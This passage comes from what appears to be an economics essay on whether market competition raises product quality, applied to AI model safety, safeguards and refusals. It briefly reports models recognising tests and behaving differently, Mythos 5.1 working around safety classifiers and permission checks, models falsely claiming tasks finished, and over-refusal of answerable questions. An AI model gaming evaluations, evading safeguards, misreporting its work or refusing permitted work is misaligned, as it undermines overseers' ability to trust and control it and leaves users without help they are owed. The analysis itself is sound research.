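With a fixed cost of $0.50, near-universal understanding among users would lead one provider to offer the reliable model, while a minimum standard would force both to offer it and raise welfare by $1.50 per user. But if reliability were worth only $1, as it might be for casual drafting, the same standard would lower welfare by $0.50. Liability could also end the trap if an ordinary model cost its provider at least about $1.06 more per user in expected damages than a reliable one. Its main advantage here is that it doesn't depend on what users understand. The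 economic model includes damages only as a cost to the provider and leaves out their value to the users who receive them.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that certificates are always truthful and that users who can't read them infer nothing from a high price or a missing certificate. The trap would be narrower if users were more sophisticated, while misleading certificates would widen it. The most important quantity is the share of users who understand reliability, which nobody has measured in this setting. In support, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Biermann and colleagues, in which people could still perceive an algorithm's advice as a credence good after using it repeatedly.

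### What a buyer can learn about an AI model's safety

The safety of an AI model includes qualities of all three kinds.

| Aspect of safety | Kind of quality |
|---|---|
| Which requests the model refuses | Search, if the buyer can try it first |
| Frequent mistakes in work that the buyer can check | Experience |
| Mistakes in work that the buyer can't check | Credence |
| Rare serious failures | Credence for one person, partly experience for a large firm |
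| Resistance to people who try to get around the filters | Credence for most buyers |
| Help that the model gives other users to cause harm | Credence |

Buyers can easily notice the refusals and delays that safeguards cause, but seldom see the harm that safeguards prevent. Even a buyer who wants safety may therefore be unable to reward it.

Large buyers are more likely than small ones to see rare failures. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, someone who gives it 1,000 tasks a year has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure that year. With a yearly interest rate of 10 percent, if reputation depended on that person's experience alone, keeping the developer from cutting corners would require a premium of ten times what it saves by doing so. A company that gives the model a million tasks a year can expect ten failures, though its staff have to recognise them.

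Individual users could do as well by pooling what they see, as Klein and Leffler's customers do. Published incidents help them do this, but only for failures that somebody detected, traced to the model and reported. A developer that monitors its models closely may publish more incidents than a careless one, so buyers can't rank developers by the number of incidents. An incident may also concern a version that the developer has since replaced. Lawsuits such as *Garcia* also reveal some failures, but usually only after somebody has been hurt.

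Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. These disclosures meet the conditions of the unravelling argument only in part. The developer usually chooses which tests to run and how to describe them, so buyers may be unable to compare two cards or check either one. A clean result may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence would take about 300,000 clean tests that resemble real use.

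Outside evaluators reduce the problem of developers judging their own work, but they generally need the developer to give them access, and their findings apply to the version and safeguards they tested. Groups that grade AI companies on safety make the evidence easier to read, which in Zhang and colleagues' model would increase the share of users who can reward quality. These grades depend heavily on companies' published policies and practices, so they measure effort and openness better than how a particular model behaves, and a buyer who reads them may still not know whose model is safer.

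Another weakness of all behavioural tests is that some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and never fails those. Testers would measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong number. Records of real use don't have this bias, but the developer holds most of them.

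## Does market concentration lower quality in real industries?

Theory alone can't settle whether firms with fewer rivals make worse products, because the answer changes with a model's assumptions. Economists have looked for evidence in older industries that have better public records than AI does. For example, American airlines report when each flight reaches the gate, and government insurance data show which heart attack patients die.

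### Why the question is hard to test

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal firms. Suppose a town has two hospitals that each treat half the patients. If one of them becomes much better and attracts 80 percent of patients, the index rises from 0.5 to 0.68. Someone comparing this town with others would find good care in a concentrated market, but the good care caused the concentration.

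The error can also go in the other direction. Researchers have often drawn a hospital's market as a circle just wide enough to include 60 or 75 percent of its patients. In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, Kessler and McClellan (1999) point out that a very good hospital attracts patients from further away, so its circle is wider and probably contains more rivals. Competition then seems to improve care even if it has no effect.

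Quality is also difficult to measure. An airline can improve its on-time record by scheduling more time for each flight. A hospital can report fewer deaths by sending patients home sooner, so that fewer die on its premises. Partly because of this difficulty, competition authorities rarely consider quality when they assess mergers, according to Smith School of Business' *The Quality Hit From Cartels and Monopolies*.

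Prices usually change at the same time as quality. Goolsbee and Syverson, in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, found that airlines cut fares significantly on routes that Southwest, a low-cost airline, seemed likely to enter. More than half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it started flying those routes. If those airlines also became less punctual, passengers might still prefer the cheaper flights.

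Research methods differ in what they can show about concentration and quality. Comparing many markets shows whether quality is lower where concentration is higher, but not why. Following the same markets over time, as Hotz and Xiao did for child care, at least rules out lasting differences between markets as the cause. Studies of entry show how existing firms react to a new rival, although rivals choose which markets to enter. Studies of mergers show the combined effect of losing a rival and joining two operations.

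Economists can't use any of these methods to tell whether quality was too high or too low to begin with. To find out, they use a structural model. They estimate buyers' tastes and firms' costs from data on prices, sales and quality, then calculate the quality a planner would choose. The result depends on what they assume about how buyers choose and how firms compete.

### Cable television

Cable television suits these models because a system's better bundles contain every channel in its cheaper ones. Until satellite television spread in the late 1990s, most systems were also local monopolies. *The Welfare Effects of Endogenous Quality Choice* (Crawford and Shum, 2006), a preliminary draft, fits a version of Mussa and Rosen's model to the industry. In markets with three bundles, it estimates that the two cheaper ones were 5 and 24 percent below the efficient quality for the households just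 willing to buy them. In markets with two bundles, the cheaper one was an estimated 23 percent below it.

Crawford and Shum assumed the theory was right when they estimated how much a cable monopolist lowers quality, so their estimates are weak evidence for it.

Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2019), in *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets*, used a more flexible model that allowed quality to be too high or too low. They had almost 12,000 yearly observations of cable systems from 1997 to 2006. They measured a bundle's quality by counting its channels, giving more weight to channels that cost cable systems more. The table shows how a planner would change the average bundle.

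| | Planner changes quality only | Planner changes quality and price |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of low, medium and high bundles | +55%, +7%, +7% | −23%, −37%, −55% |
| Price of low, medium and high bundles | unchanged | −33%, −59%, −74% |
| Consumer surplus | +43% | +116% |
| Total surplus | +10% | +17% |

If prices stay where the firms set them, quality is too low, as Spence showed for any firm with a fixed price. But a planner who could also change prices would sell much smaller bundles at much lower prices. The planner would cut the quality of the best bundle by 55 percent, which means the firms' best bundle was more than twice as good as the planner's.

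Crawford and colleagues attribute this excess to satellite companies, which sold larger bundles than cable systems did. The example of the light maker that sells to Fay and Gus shows how a high-quality rival can have this effect. Suppose another company starts selling a light of quality 6 everywhere at a fixed price of $14.50. Fay wouldn't buy it, but Gus would gain $3.50, so the original firm has to offer him at least that much to keep him. If it keeps his light at quality 3, it has to cut the price to $5.50. Fay would then gain 50 cents by buying Gus's light, so the firm would have to give her the same gain on the light meant for her.

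The firm earns more if it raises the quality of Gus's light to 3.5 and charges $7. Gus still gains $3.50, but Fay is no longer tempted to buy his light, because it is worth exactly $7 to her. The firm can charge her the full $4 for a light of quality 2, and its profit per pair of buyers rises from $2.50 to about $2.88. Gus now gets a better light than he would choose if lights sold at cost. Fay's light is no longer too poor, because the firm no longer needs to keep Gus from buying it.

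Crawford and colleagues checked their explanation by simulating a typical two-bundle market, Evansville, Illinois, in 1997. With satellite competition, the quality of the better bundle was about 80 percent above the planner's level. Without it, quality equaled the planner's level, as Mussa and Rosen's rule of no distortion at the top predicts. Satellite companies sold the same bundles at the same prices nationwide, so a local cable system could copy them without provoking a response. Cable systems with only one bundle mostly provided too little quality, probably because their costs were too high to compete with satellite.

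The size of the excess depends on what counts as a cost. In the model, the cost of a larger bundle includes the fees that cable systems pay channel owners for programmes. But those fees are income for the channel owners, and showing an existing channel to one more home costs society almost nothing. A planner who also counted channel owners' profits would probably choose larger bundles than those in the table.

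### Supermarkets

In *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, Matsa (2011) used the detailed records behind the US consumer price index to measure how often stores ran out of products. Shoppers notice an empty shelf at once and can go elsewhere next time. Stores that faced more intense competition had fewer stockouts, and competition from Walmart reduced them by about a third among large chains. Matsa concludes that the risk of losing customers gives supermarkets a strong reason to invest in quality.

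Walmart also competes on price, and lower prices leave stores with less to spend on quality. Stores still ran out of stock less often, which suggests that the threat of losing customers mattered more. But Matsa's estimate doesn't show whether the extra stock was worth the cost of holding it.

### Airlines

Mazzeo (2003), in *Competition and Service Quality in the U.S. Airline Industry*, studied about 770,000 flights between 50 American airports in three months of 2000. After he controlled for weather, congestion, time of day, airline and airport, flights on routes with only one nonstop airline arrived 1.35 minutes later than flights on other routes. The average flight was 10.7 minutes late, and a thunderstorm added more than 12 minutes, so competition had only a small effect.

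The true effect may be larger, because airlines also seemed to schedule extra time for flights on routes without competitors. Delays on these routes were worse when flights left from the airline's own hub, where it could move a plane or crew to a competitive route. Mazzeo thinks airlines may be allocating resources this way, though he found no sign that they put older planes on routes without competitors. *The Nonlinear Effects of Market Structure on Service Quality* reports a similar pattern for 5,472 combinations of route and airline between 2005 and 2012. Delays and cancellations rose with concentration, but not in proportion to it.

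Passengers seem to care about delays. Bilotkach and Pai (2020), in *A Price for Delays*, estimate that each extra minute of delay caused by the airline lowers fares by $2.70 to $5.13. At that rate, Mazzeo's 1.35 minutes would lower a fare by about $4 to $7.

Entry by a rival gave a different result. Prince and Simon (2015), in *Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?*, found that airlines became less punctual when Southwest entered a route, or even threatened to. They saw this only when the rival was a low-cost airline. The existing airlines may have been cutting costs to match lower fares. Or, because Southwest was already among the most punctual airlines, they may have chosen to differ from it, as Shaked and Sutton's firms do. Prince and Simon couldn't tell which explanation was right.

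Gil and Kim (2021), in *Does competition increase quality?*, used airline mergers to deal with the problem that airlines choose which routes to enter. If one airline serves Boston, another serves Omaha, and neither flies between the two cities, a merger makes the combined airline more likely to start that route. This changes competition on the route for reasons that usually have little to do with the route itself. In data on 7,762 markets from 1993 to 2013, existing airlines responded to entry with more flights and fewer delays and cancellations, and fares didn't rise significantly.

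These results conflict with Prince and Simon's. The type of entrant doesn't explain the conflict, because the airlines in Gil and Kim's study also improved service in response to low-cost rivals. Punctuality may get worse when an airline cuts costs to survive a fare war, and improve when the airline can still earn a margin on the passengers it keeps, but neither study shows this directly.

The effect of an airline merger on quality depends on whether the two airlines used to compete. Chen and Gayle (2018) studied Delta's merger with Northwest and United's with Continental in *Mergers and Product Quality*. They measured how direct a trip was by dividing the nonstop distance by the distance flown, so a connecting trip that covers 1,250 miles between cities 1,000 miles apart scores 80 percent.

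| Merger | Change in directness where the airlines had not competed | Change where they had | Value to a typical passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta and Northwest | +0.45% | −1.35% | $1.00 gain, $3.01 loss |
| Continental and United | +5.28% | −1.05% | $11.77 gain, $2.34 loss |

The merged airlines could coordinate their networks everywhere, but where they had been rivals, they also lost a reason to offer direct trips. After United and Continental merged, quality did not fall the most where they had competed most closely. Chen and Gayle's explanation is that very close rivals earn too little to spend much on quality, so they have less quality to lose in a merger.

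Prince and Simon (2017) found in *The Impact of Mergers on Quality Provision* that five airline mergers did little harm to punctuality and probably improved it in the long run. This doesn't contradict Chen and Gayle's result, because a merged airline may run its flights more punctually while offering fewer direct ones.

Competition has a clearer effect on features that passengers can see. Kim, Liu and Rupp (2016), in *When Do Firms Offer Higher Product Quality?*, found that US airlines offered more Wi-Fi, entertainment and power sockets on more competitive routes, although the effect depended on which airlines were competing.

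### Hospitals

Insured patients pay little or nothing extra for better care, so hospitals compete for them mainly on quality. Whether this is good for patients depends partly on how prices are set. If the government fixes a price above the cost of treating one more patient, each hospital has a reason to improve its care to attract more patients. But hospitals may then spend money on equipment and treatment that hardly improve health, a problem economists call the medical arms race.

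Kessler and McClellan tested both possibilities on elderly Americans insured by Medicare, a government programme, who were treated for heart attacks between 1985 and 1994. To avoid the errors in the usual measures of concentration, they predicted how many patients each hospital would receive based only on distance and other observable characteristics, and used those predictions to measure competition. A hospital therefore couldn't appear to face more or less competition just because it was unusually good.

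NBER's *Hospital Competition Improves Quality and Lowers Cost* reports that the death rate after heart attacks was about 1.5 percentage points higher for patients in the least competitive quarter of markets than for those in the most competitive quarter. Kessler and McClellan found that treatment was cheaper in the least competitive areas before 1991, so competition had an ambiguous effect on welfare. In the 1990s, the effect on cost changed and competition unambiguously improved welfare. They attribute part of the change to the growth of health plans that bargain with hospitals over costs.

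Kessler and Geppert, in *The Effects of Competition on Variation in the Quality and Cost of Medical Care*, grouped patients by how ill they were, assuming that sicker patients value quality more. In less competitive markets, the sickest patients got less intensive treatment and were more likely to die. Less sick patients got more intensive treatment but had no better results than similar patients in competitive markets. This reverses the pattern in Mussa and Rosen's model, probably because a hospital can't charge its sickest patients more for better care.

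#### The English reform

In 2006, the National Health Service in England began paying hospitals fixed prices for almost all treatments and required family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. Previously, local agencies had negotiated prices with hospitals, and doctors usually sent patients to the local hospital. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared how results changed after the reform at hospitals with many nearby rivals and at those with few, so changes that affected all hospitals equally, such as better drugs, don't explain any difference between the two groups.

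Patients in areas with more competing hospitals were more likely to die before the reform but less likely to die after it. They also had shorter stays, and their treatment cost no more.

The fall in the heart attack death rate is surprising, because people having a heart attack seldom choose their hospital. The reform let patients choose where to have planned treatment. Hospitals that improved their management, nursing or equipment to attract those patients may also have improved their emergency care, as in the earlier example where work on visible quality made hidden quality cheaper.

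The opposite happened when English hospitals competed on negotiated prices in the 1990s and information on quality was scarce. Propper, Burgess and Gossage found in 2008 that hospitals with more competitors had higher death rates from heart attacks but shorter waiting times. The agencies that bought care could easily see waiting times but not death rates, so the hospitals seem to have moved effort from preventing deaths to shortening waits.

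Other evidence is mixed. Gaynor and colleagues cite a study of the Los Angeles area in which Medicare patients with heart attacks or pneumonia did worse in more competitive markets, and another that found no effect of concentration on death rates. They report that most research on fixed prices still finds that competition improves quality. They also report that theory gives no general prediction when hospitals negotiate prices.

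Mergers are a more direct test, and Chen and Gayle judge that more of the evidence suggests they worsen clinical care than improve it. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Beaulieu and colleagues (2020) compared 246 American hospitals that had been taken over with almost 2,000 that had not. Patients rated their experience somewhat worse after a takeover, but death rates and readmissions didn't change significantly. Mergers may have little effect on clinical care, or the effect may be too small to detect.

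### When customers don't want the quality

In all of these industries, the customers want the quality that researchers measured. But car owners generally don't want a strict emissions test, because a car that fails needs repairs, while the benefit of cleaner air goes mostly to other people. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

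The state limited what emissions testing stations could charge, so they competed on something other than price, as English hospitals did after 2006. Competition made both more responsive to their customers. Hospitals attracted patients by treating them better, but testing stations attracted drivers by letting dirty cars pass, even though the law was meant to protect everyone else from the pollution.

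Credit ratings have a similar problem. Companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings that investors rely on, so an agency that fears losing a client to a rival has a reason to rate generously. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. Where Fitch had a larger share of the market, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, which were less closely related to bond yields and predicted defaults less accurately.

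This evidence is weaker than the evidence on emissions tests because Fitch's market share wasn't randomly assigned. Bae, Kang and Wang argued in 2015 that differences between industries explain the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings.

### Safety and thin profits

Competition can also affect quality by reducing the money available for it. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Those with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, especially the smaller airlines. Passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance, so an airline short of money could cut it without losing customers straight away. Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation also predicts that lower profits can lead to lower quality.

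But Rose measured profit, not competition, and bad management may make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe. American airline accident rates also kept falling after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes and competition increased. The government still regulated safety, so this record doesn't show how competition would have affected safety without those rules.

Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty?*, found that supermarket chains that took on a lot of debt had more products out of stock, even though empty shelves can drive customers away. Firms short of cash may be even more willing to neglect qualities that customers don't notice.

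### Who sees the quality, and who benefits

The number of competitors matters less than what customers see and want.

| Quality | Can the customer see it? | Who benefits? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products in stock | Yes | Customer | Better |
| Wi-Fi and power sockets on flights | Yes | Customer | Better |
| Punctual flights | Partly | Customer | Usually better, worse in Prince and Simon's study |
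| Size of cable bundles | Yes | Customer | Better, to the point of excess |
| Survival in hospital, fixed prices | Poorly | Customer | Mostly better |
| Survival in hospital, negotiated prices | Hardly | Customer | Mixed, worse in England in the 1990s |
| Strict emissions tests | Yes | Mostly other people | Worse |
| Accurate credit ratings | Partly | Investors, who don't choose the agency | Probably worse |

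This pattern comes from comparing industries that differ in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a study designed to test it. A better test would compare quality in a single industry before and after a change in what customers can see. The English hospitals come close, but the government also changed the price system when it gave patients more information. Mazzeo cites a 1999 study by Foreman and Shea, who found that average delays fell after airlines had to publish their punctuality records. That supports the idea that visibility matters even when the number of airlines stays the same.

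The evidence as a whole is also biased toward quality that outsiders can observe. Researchers can study only qualities that someone has recorded, and customers or regulators can often see the same records. Published studies therefore include many cases like empty shelves and late flights, and few in which only the firm knows how good its product is.

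## Do all buyers of AI models want more safety?

Competition made New York's emissions tests more lenient because drivers didn't want strict ones. Its effect on AI safety should likewise depend on whether customers want the kind of safety in question. A model that never deletes a user's files by mistake is safer than one that does, and so is a model that refuses to help write a computer virus, but most customers benefit directly only from the first.

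The table applies the equal-price test to four kinds of safety.

| Kind of safety | Who gains | Would every buyer choose more at the same price? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and protection of the user | The user | Yes, unless the model becomes reliable by refusing more often |
| Refusals and content limits | Some users and the people around them | No, a school might and a novelist might not |
| Safeguards against misuse | Mostly strangers | No, many would choose slightly less |
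| Control of the model's own unwanted actions | The user, the developer and strangers | Mostly, when the actions would hurt the user |

Safeguards against misuse, such as those that stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, usually protect people who are not customers. Ordinary customers never want help with an attack, so the safeguards affect them only when they block a harmless request by mistake. Some buyers, such as a shop that lets the public talk to a chatbot on its website, do want these safeguards.

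The four kinds of safety don't always improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest large models reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has finished a task, but that it cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A single safety score would not show that customers gained while other people may have lost.

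### How users rate refusals

One way to make a model more reliable is to have it decline to answer when it is unsure. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses. Some responses were correct, some were false but plausible, and four of the five groups also saw refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones and least with refusals, even though they could tell that the false answers were less accurate.

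Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. People also didn't rate a system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused. But the researchers chose the questions, and someone about to act on medical advice may well prefer a refusal to a guess.

A model can also be too cautious. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which the model with the lowest rate of false answers wrongly refused 57 percent of the questions that had an answer. Buyers could reasonably disagree about whether that model was the best.

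Another experiment, *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), studied refusals over possible harm. It gave 480 Americans requests to make of a chatbot, along with a harmless or a harmful motive. For example, a person asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book, or might want to use them to offend a particular group. People preferred a full answer whatever their motive, and those with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals. Since participants were playing a part, their ratings may not match those of people who really mean harm.

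The refusal they disliked least was a vague, general answer that didn't mention leaving anything out. It drew less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. But users may resent this approach if they discover it. Anthropic at first hid a safeguard that limited how much its Claude Fable 5 model would help develop advanced language models. After users objected, the company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limit visible.

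Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used records of real conversations to estimate whether refusals drive people away, which ratings in an experiment don't show. Because a language model's replies are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. He looked only at requests that an automatic filter rated as at least slightly risky.

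In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would continue by 3 to 17 percentage points. There was no clear effect in the other six. The drop also differed between users of the same model. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in a sample of ordinary traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with extra risky requests. In the riskier sample, 78 percent of the messages that GPT-3.5-turbo users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

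Simple comparisons exaggerate the effect of refusals, because people who make risky requests are less likely to continue anyway. After Kireyev adjusted for this, one model's apparent loss shrank from 21 points to 3. He also reports a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. An answer's win rate fell from 36 percent to 8 percent when it refused on ethical grounds, but Pasch did not make a similar adjustment.

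The models Kireyev studied are old, and their users were disproportionately enthusiasts and testers. Someone who stops writing after a refusal may also come back the next day, so these figures can't be turned into a price. They do suggest that a refusal often has negative value to the person who receives it, and that this value varies between groups.

### When buyers would pay to remove a safeguard

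In most of the models so far, some buyers value quality more than others, but none dislikes it. Suppose instead that five parents and five novelists subscribe to a chatbot that costs nothing to copy. Without content limits, it is worth $30 a month to each parent and $20 to each novelist. Adding the limits would cost the developer nothing, and would make the chatbot worth $3 more to each parent and $2 less to each novelist.

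A developer that can sell only one version earns the most without the limits, selling to all ten people at $20 for a total of $200. With the limits, it would earn $180 by charging everyone $18, or $165 by charging $33 and selling only to parents. The novelists are the marginal buyers, and each would pay $2 to avoid the limits, while the average valuation of the limits across all ten people is $0.50. Adding the limits would therefore raise the chatbot's total value to its users by $5, but the developer leaves them out, which is an example of Spence's underprovision at given output.

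If parents were the marginal buyers, the result could reverse, and the developer might impose limits that most customers disliked. So we can't predict whether a safeguard will be too weak or too strict just from knowing that some buyers dislike it.

Selling two versions solves the problem in this example. The developer can charge $20 for the version without limits and $23 for the version with limits. A parent gains $10 from either, and will choose the limited version if its price drops by a cent. A novelist would pay at most $18 for the limited version, so he won't buy it. The developer earns about $215, and each customer gets the version they prefer.

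The two versions are horizontally differentiated because, at equal prices, parents would choose the one with the limits and novelists would choose the one without them. Unlike the maker of Fay's light, the developer doesn't have to spoil one version to keep the other group from buying it. A rule requiring the limits in every chatbot would leave novelists with something they value less and would not improve anything for parents.

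### One model with two sets of safeguards

Some developers already sell the same model with different safeguards to different buyers. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with added safeguards, while a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

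The extra safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. The same happens when somebody seems to be collecting Fable's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic argues that competitors could release such models without safeguards, though this restriction also protects its business.

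At launch, Anthropic estimated that its safeguards would affect fewer than 5 percent of sessions and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. It said the two models performed effectively the same in the remaining sessions. It later suspended access to both. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it introduced a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming.

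At launch, both models cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model writes. This would be a real equal-price test if Anthropic let everyone choose between them. Most people would hardly notice which one they had, a security specialist would choose Mythos, and few would insist on Fable. Judged only by buyers' own preferences, Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, would be the better product and Fable a damaged good.

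The 5.1 versions, released in September, work in much the same way. Anthropic says they have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its classifiers consistently intervene. Anthropic therefore recommends Opus 5, with access through a verification program, to security customers whose work can't run on Fable 5.1. Opus 5 is weaker overall, but it suits these customers better because it is less restricted.

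OpenAI has restricted its newest model in a similar way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to offer the model to ordinary subscribers within days of its launch but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. According to Fortune (2026), that group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI wouldn't name the organisations.

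Less restricted models were already in demand before Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cybersecurity defenders had run into high refusal rates. In August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Quality tiers, tailoring or licences

Letting buyers choose from a menu of quality tiers can't work for a safeguard against misuse, because the buyer who most wants to remove it may be the one it is meant to stop.

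Suppose a developer has 949 office workers, 50 security specialists and one attacker as customers. A safeguard costs each office worker $1 in needless interruptions, each specialist $100 in lost work, and the attacker $2,000. It also prevents $50,000 of harm to people who are not customers. Every customer would prefer the model without it, even though the honest customers lose $5,949 in total, far less than the harm it prevents.

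If the developer sold an unrestricted version for an extra $100, both the specialists and the attacker would buy it. Any price high enough to deter the attacker would also deter every specialist. Checking applicants works better. If a check costs $20, each specialist who passes gains $80, for a total of $4,000. An attacker who passes does $50,000 of harm, so checking is worthwhile only if the attacker would pass less than about 8 percent of the time.

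Mythos fits this pattern, because buyers need permission and can't get access just by paying more. MacRumors (2026) reports that only US companies and individuals in Anthropic's trusted access programs can use Mythos 5.1 directly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also launched at the same prices, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't using the safeguards to sort customers by willingness to pay.

OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two customers with the same subscription can therefore have different safeguards that neither chose.

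In June, Anthropic also planned to give approved biologists a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Security specialists got a version without the cybersecurity safeguards but with the biology and chemistry ones. At equal prices, a biologist would pick the first and a security specialist the second, so the two versions are horizontally differentiated, although customers need approval for both.

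The companies have commercial reasons to widen access. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and that it plans to let more customers use Astra's full abilities once it is confident in how the model performs. Anthropic sells Claude Security to all business customers on its Enterprise plan. The product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their programs for weaknesses and suggest repairs for a person to review. These customers get some of the benefit of the restricted model by subscribing, without the vetting that direct access requires. Companies can therefore limit direct access to customers they trust while selling some of the benefit more widely, and the balance may shift as they find safer ways to package the same abilities.

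Even large customers that like safeguards may object to how a developer enforces them. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect complex attacks and reduce false alarms. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers pushed back. Anthropic responded with a system that stores the data under the customer's control, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* says eligible customers can use the model with no data retention until that system is ready. Customers who cared about the safety of their own data were therefore asking for less protection against misuse.

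### Is safety part of being useful?

An opposing view is that a model that does harm is a bad model, so better safety improves the product for everyone. Buyers differ on how strict a safeguard should be, but its accuracy is much closer to a vertical quality, because every honest customer would prefer a filter that stops the same attacks and interrupts less harmless work. OpenAI claims this kind of progress for Astra, which in the company's own tests handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

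It can be hard to tell whether a safety filter has become more accurate or just more permissive. Anthropic says the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false alarms, but part of the reduction comes from letting Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in software, which the earlier safeguards blocked. Security specialists benefit from either change, but a more permissive filter may leave other people worse off, while a more accurate one does not.

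Safeguards can also give ordinary customers access to a better model than they would otherwise get. In April 2026 Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group, and said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. So an office worker's alternative to Fable 5 was a weaker model, not Fable 5 without safeguards. But this argument depends on the developer refusing to sell a model without safeguards. If a rival sold one, many customers would again have a reason to prefer it.

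The disagreement is partly about whose safety is at stake. Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, uses "safety" to mean the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than of a consumer choosing a product. He accepts that competition rewards safety that helps a company win, but he suggests reserving the word for safety that companies are likely to neglect because it does not also improve performance.

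That definition excludes most of a model's reliability, because customers pay for it, but includes most protection against misuse, because the benefits go to strangers. Control of the model's own actions is partly included. Customers have good reason to avoid a model that makes unauthorised payments or destroys their data, and OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do either.

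But a model can also break rules in its user's favour. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task. A customer who gets a working program may never find out that the model ignored a restriction to produce it, or may not mind. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's outside work that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The customer gains very little from this monitoring when the restriction protects somebody else.

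## How much safety would a profit-seeking AI developer choose?

A developer that pays for monitoring to protect outsiders can't recover the cost from customers who gain nothing from it. To find how much safety it would still provide, we can replace quality with safety, s, in the monopolist's condition and add the harm a model does to outsiders.

Suppose the developer has x users. Let w(x, s) be what the marginal user believes one more unit of safety is worth, and let L be what that unit saves the developer in damages to outsiders. The developer improves safety until

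x · w(x, s) + L = marginal cost of safety.

A planner uses each user's true valuation, v, and counts all the external harm that the unit prevents, E:

∫₀ˣ v(t, s) dt + E = marginal cost of safety.

The two sides differ in three ways. The marginal user may value safety less than the average user does, users may not perceive its true value, and the developer may pay for only part of the harm it does to outsiders.

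This example uses the earlier market in which a monopolist with a development cost of s²/2 serves half the population, so the marginal user's taste for safety is 0.5 and the average user's is 0.75. Users perceive only two-fifths of what safety is worth to them. Each user also causes outsiders a harm of 0.1 × (1 − s), for which the developer is not liable.

| Return from one more unit of safety | Amount | Does the developer count it? |
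|---|---|---|
| What the marginal user would pay, times the number of users | 0.100 | Yes |
| Value that the marginal user doesn't perceive, times the number of users | 0.150 | No |
| Extra value to the keener users | 0.125 | No |
| Harm to outsiders | 0.050 | Only if it is liable |
| Total | 0.425 | |

The marginal cost of safety is s, so the developer chooses a safety of 0.1, while a planner with the same number of users would choose 0.425. Any of the three gaps can reverse. For example, users who have read frightening news stories may overestimate the danger, and a developer would then gain from providing more safety than users need.

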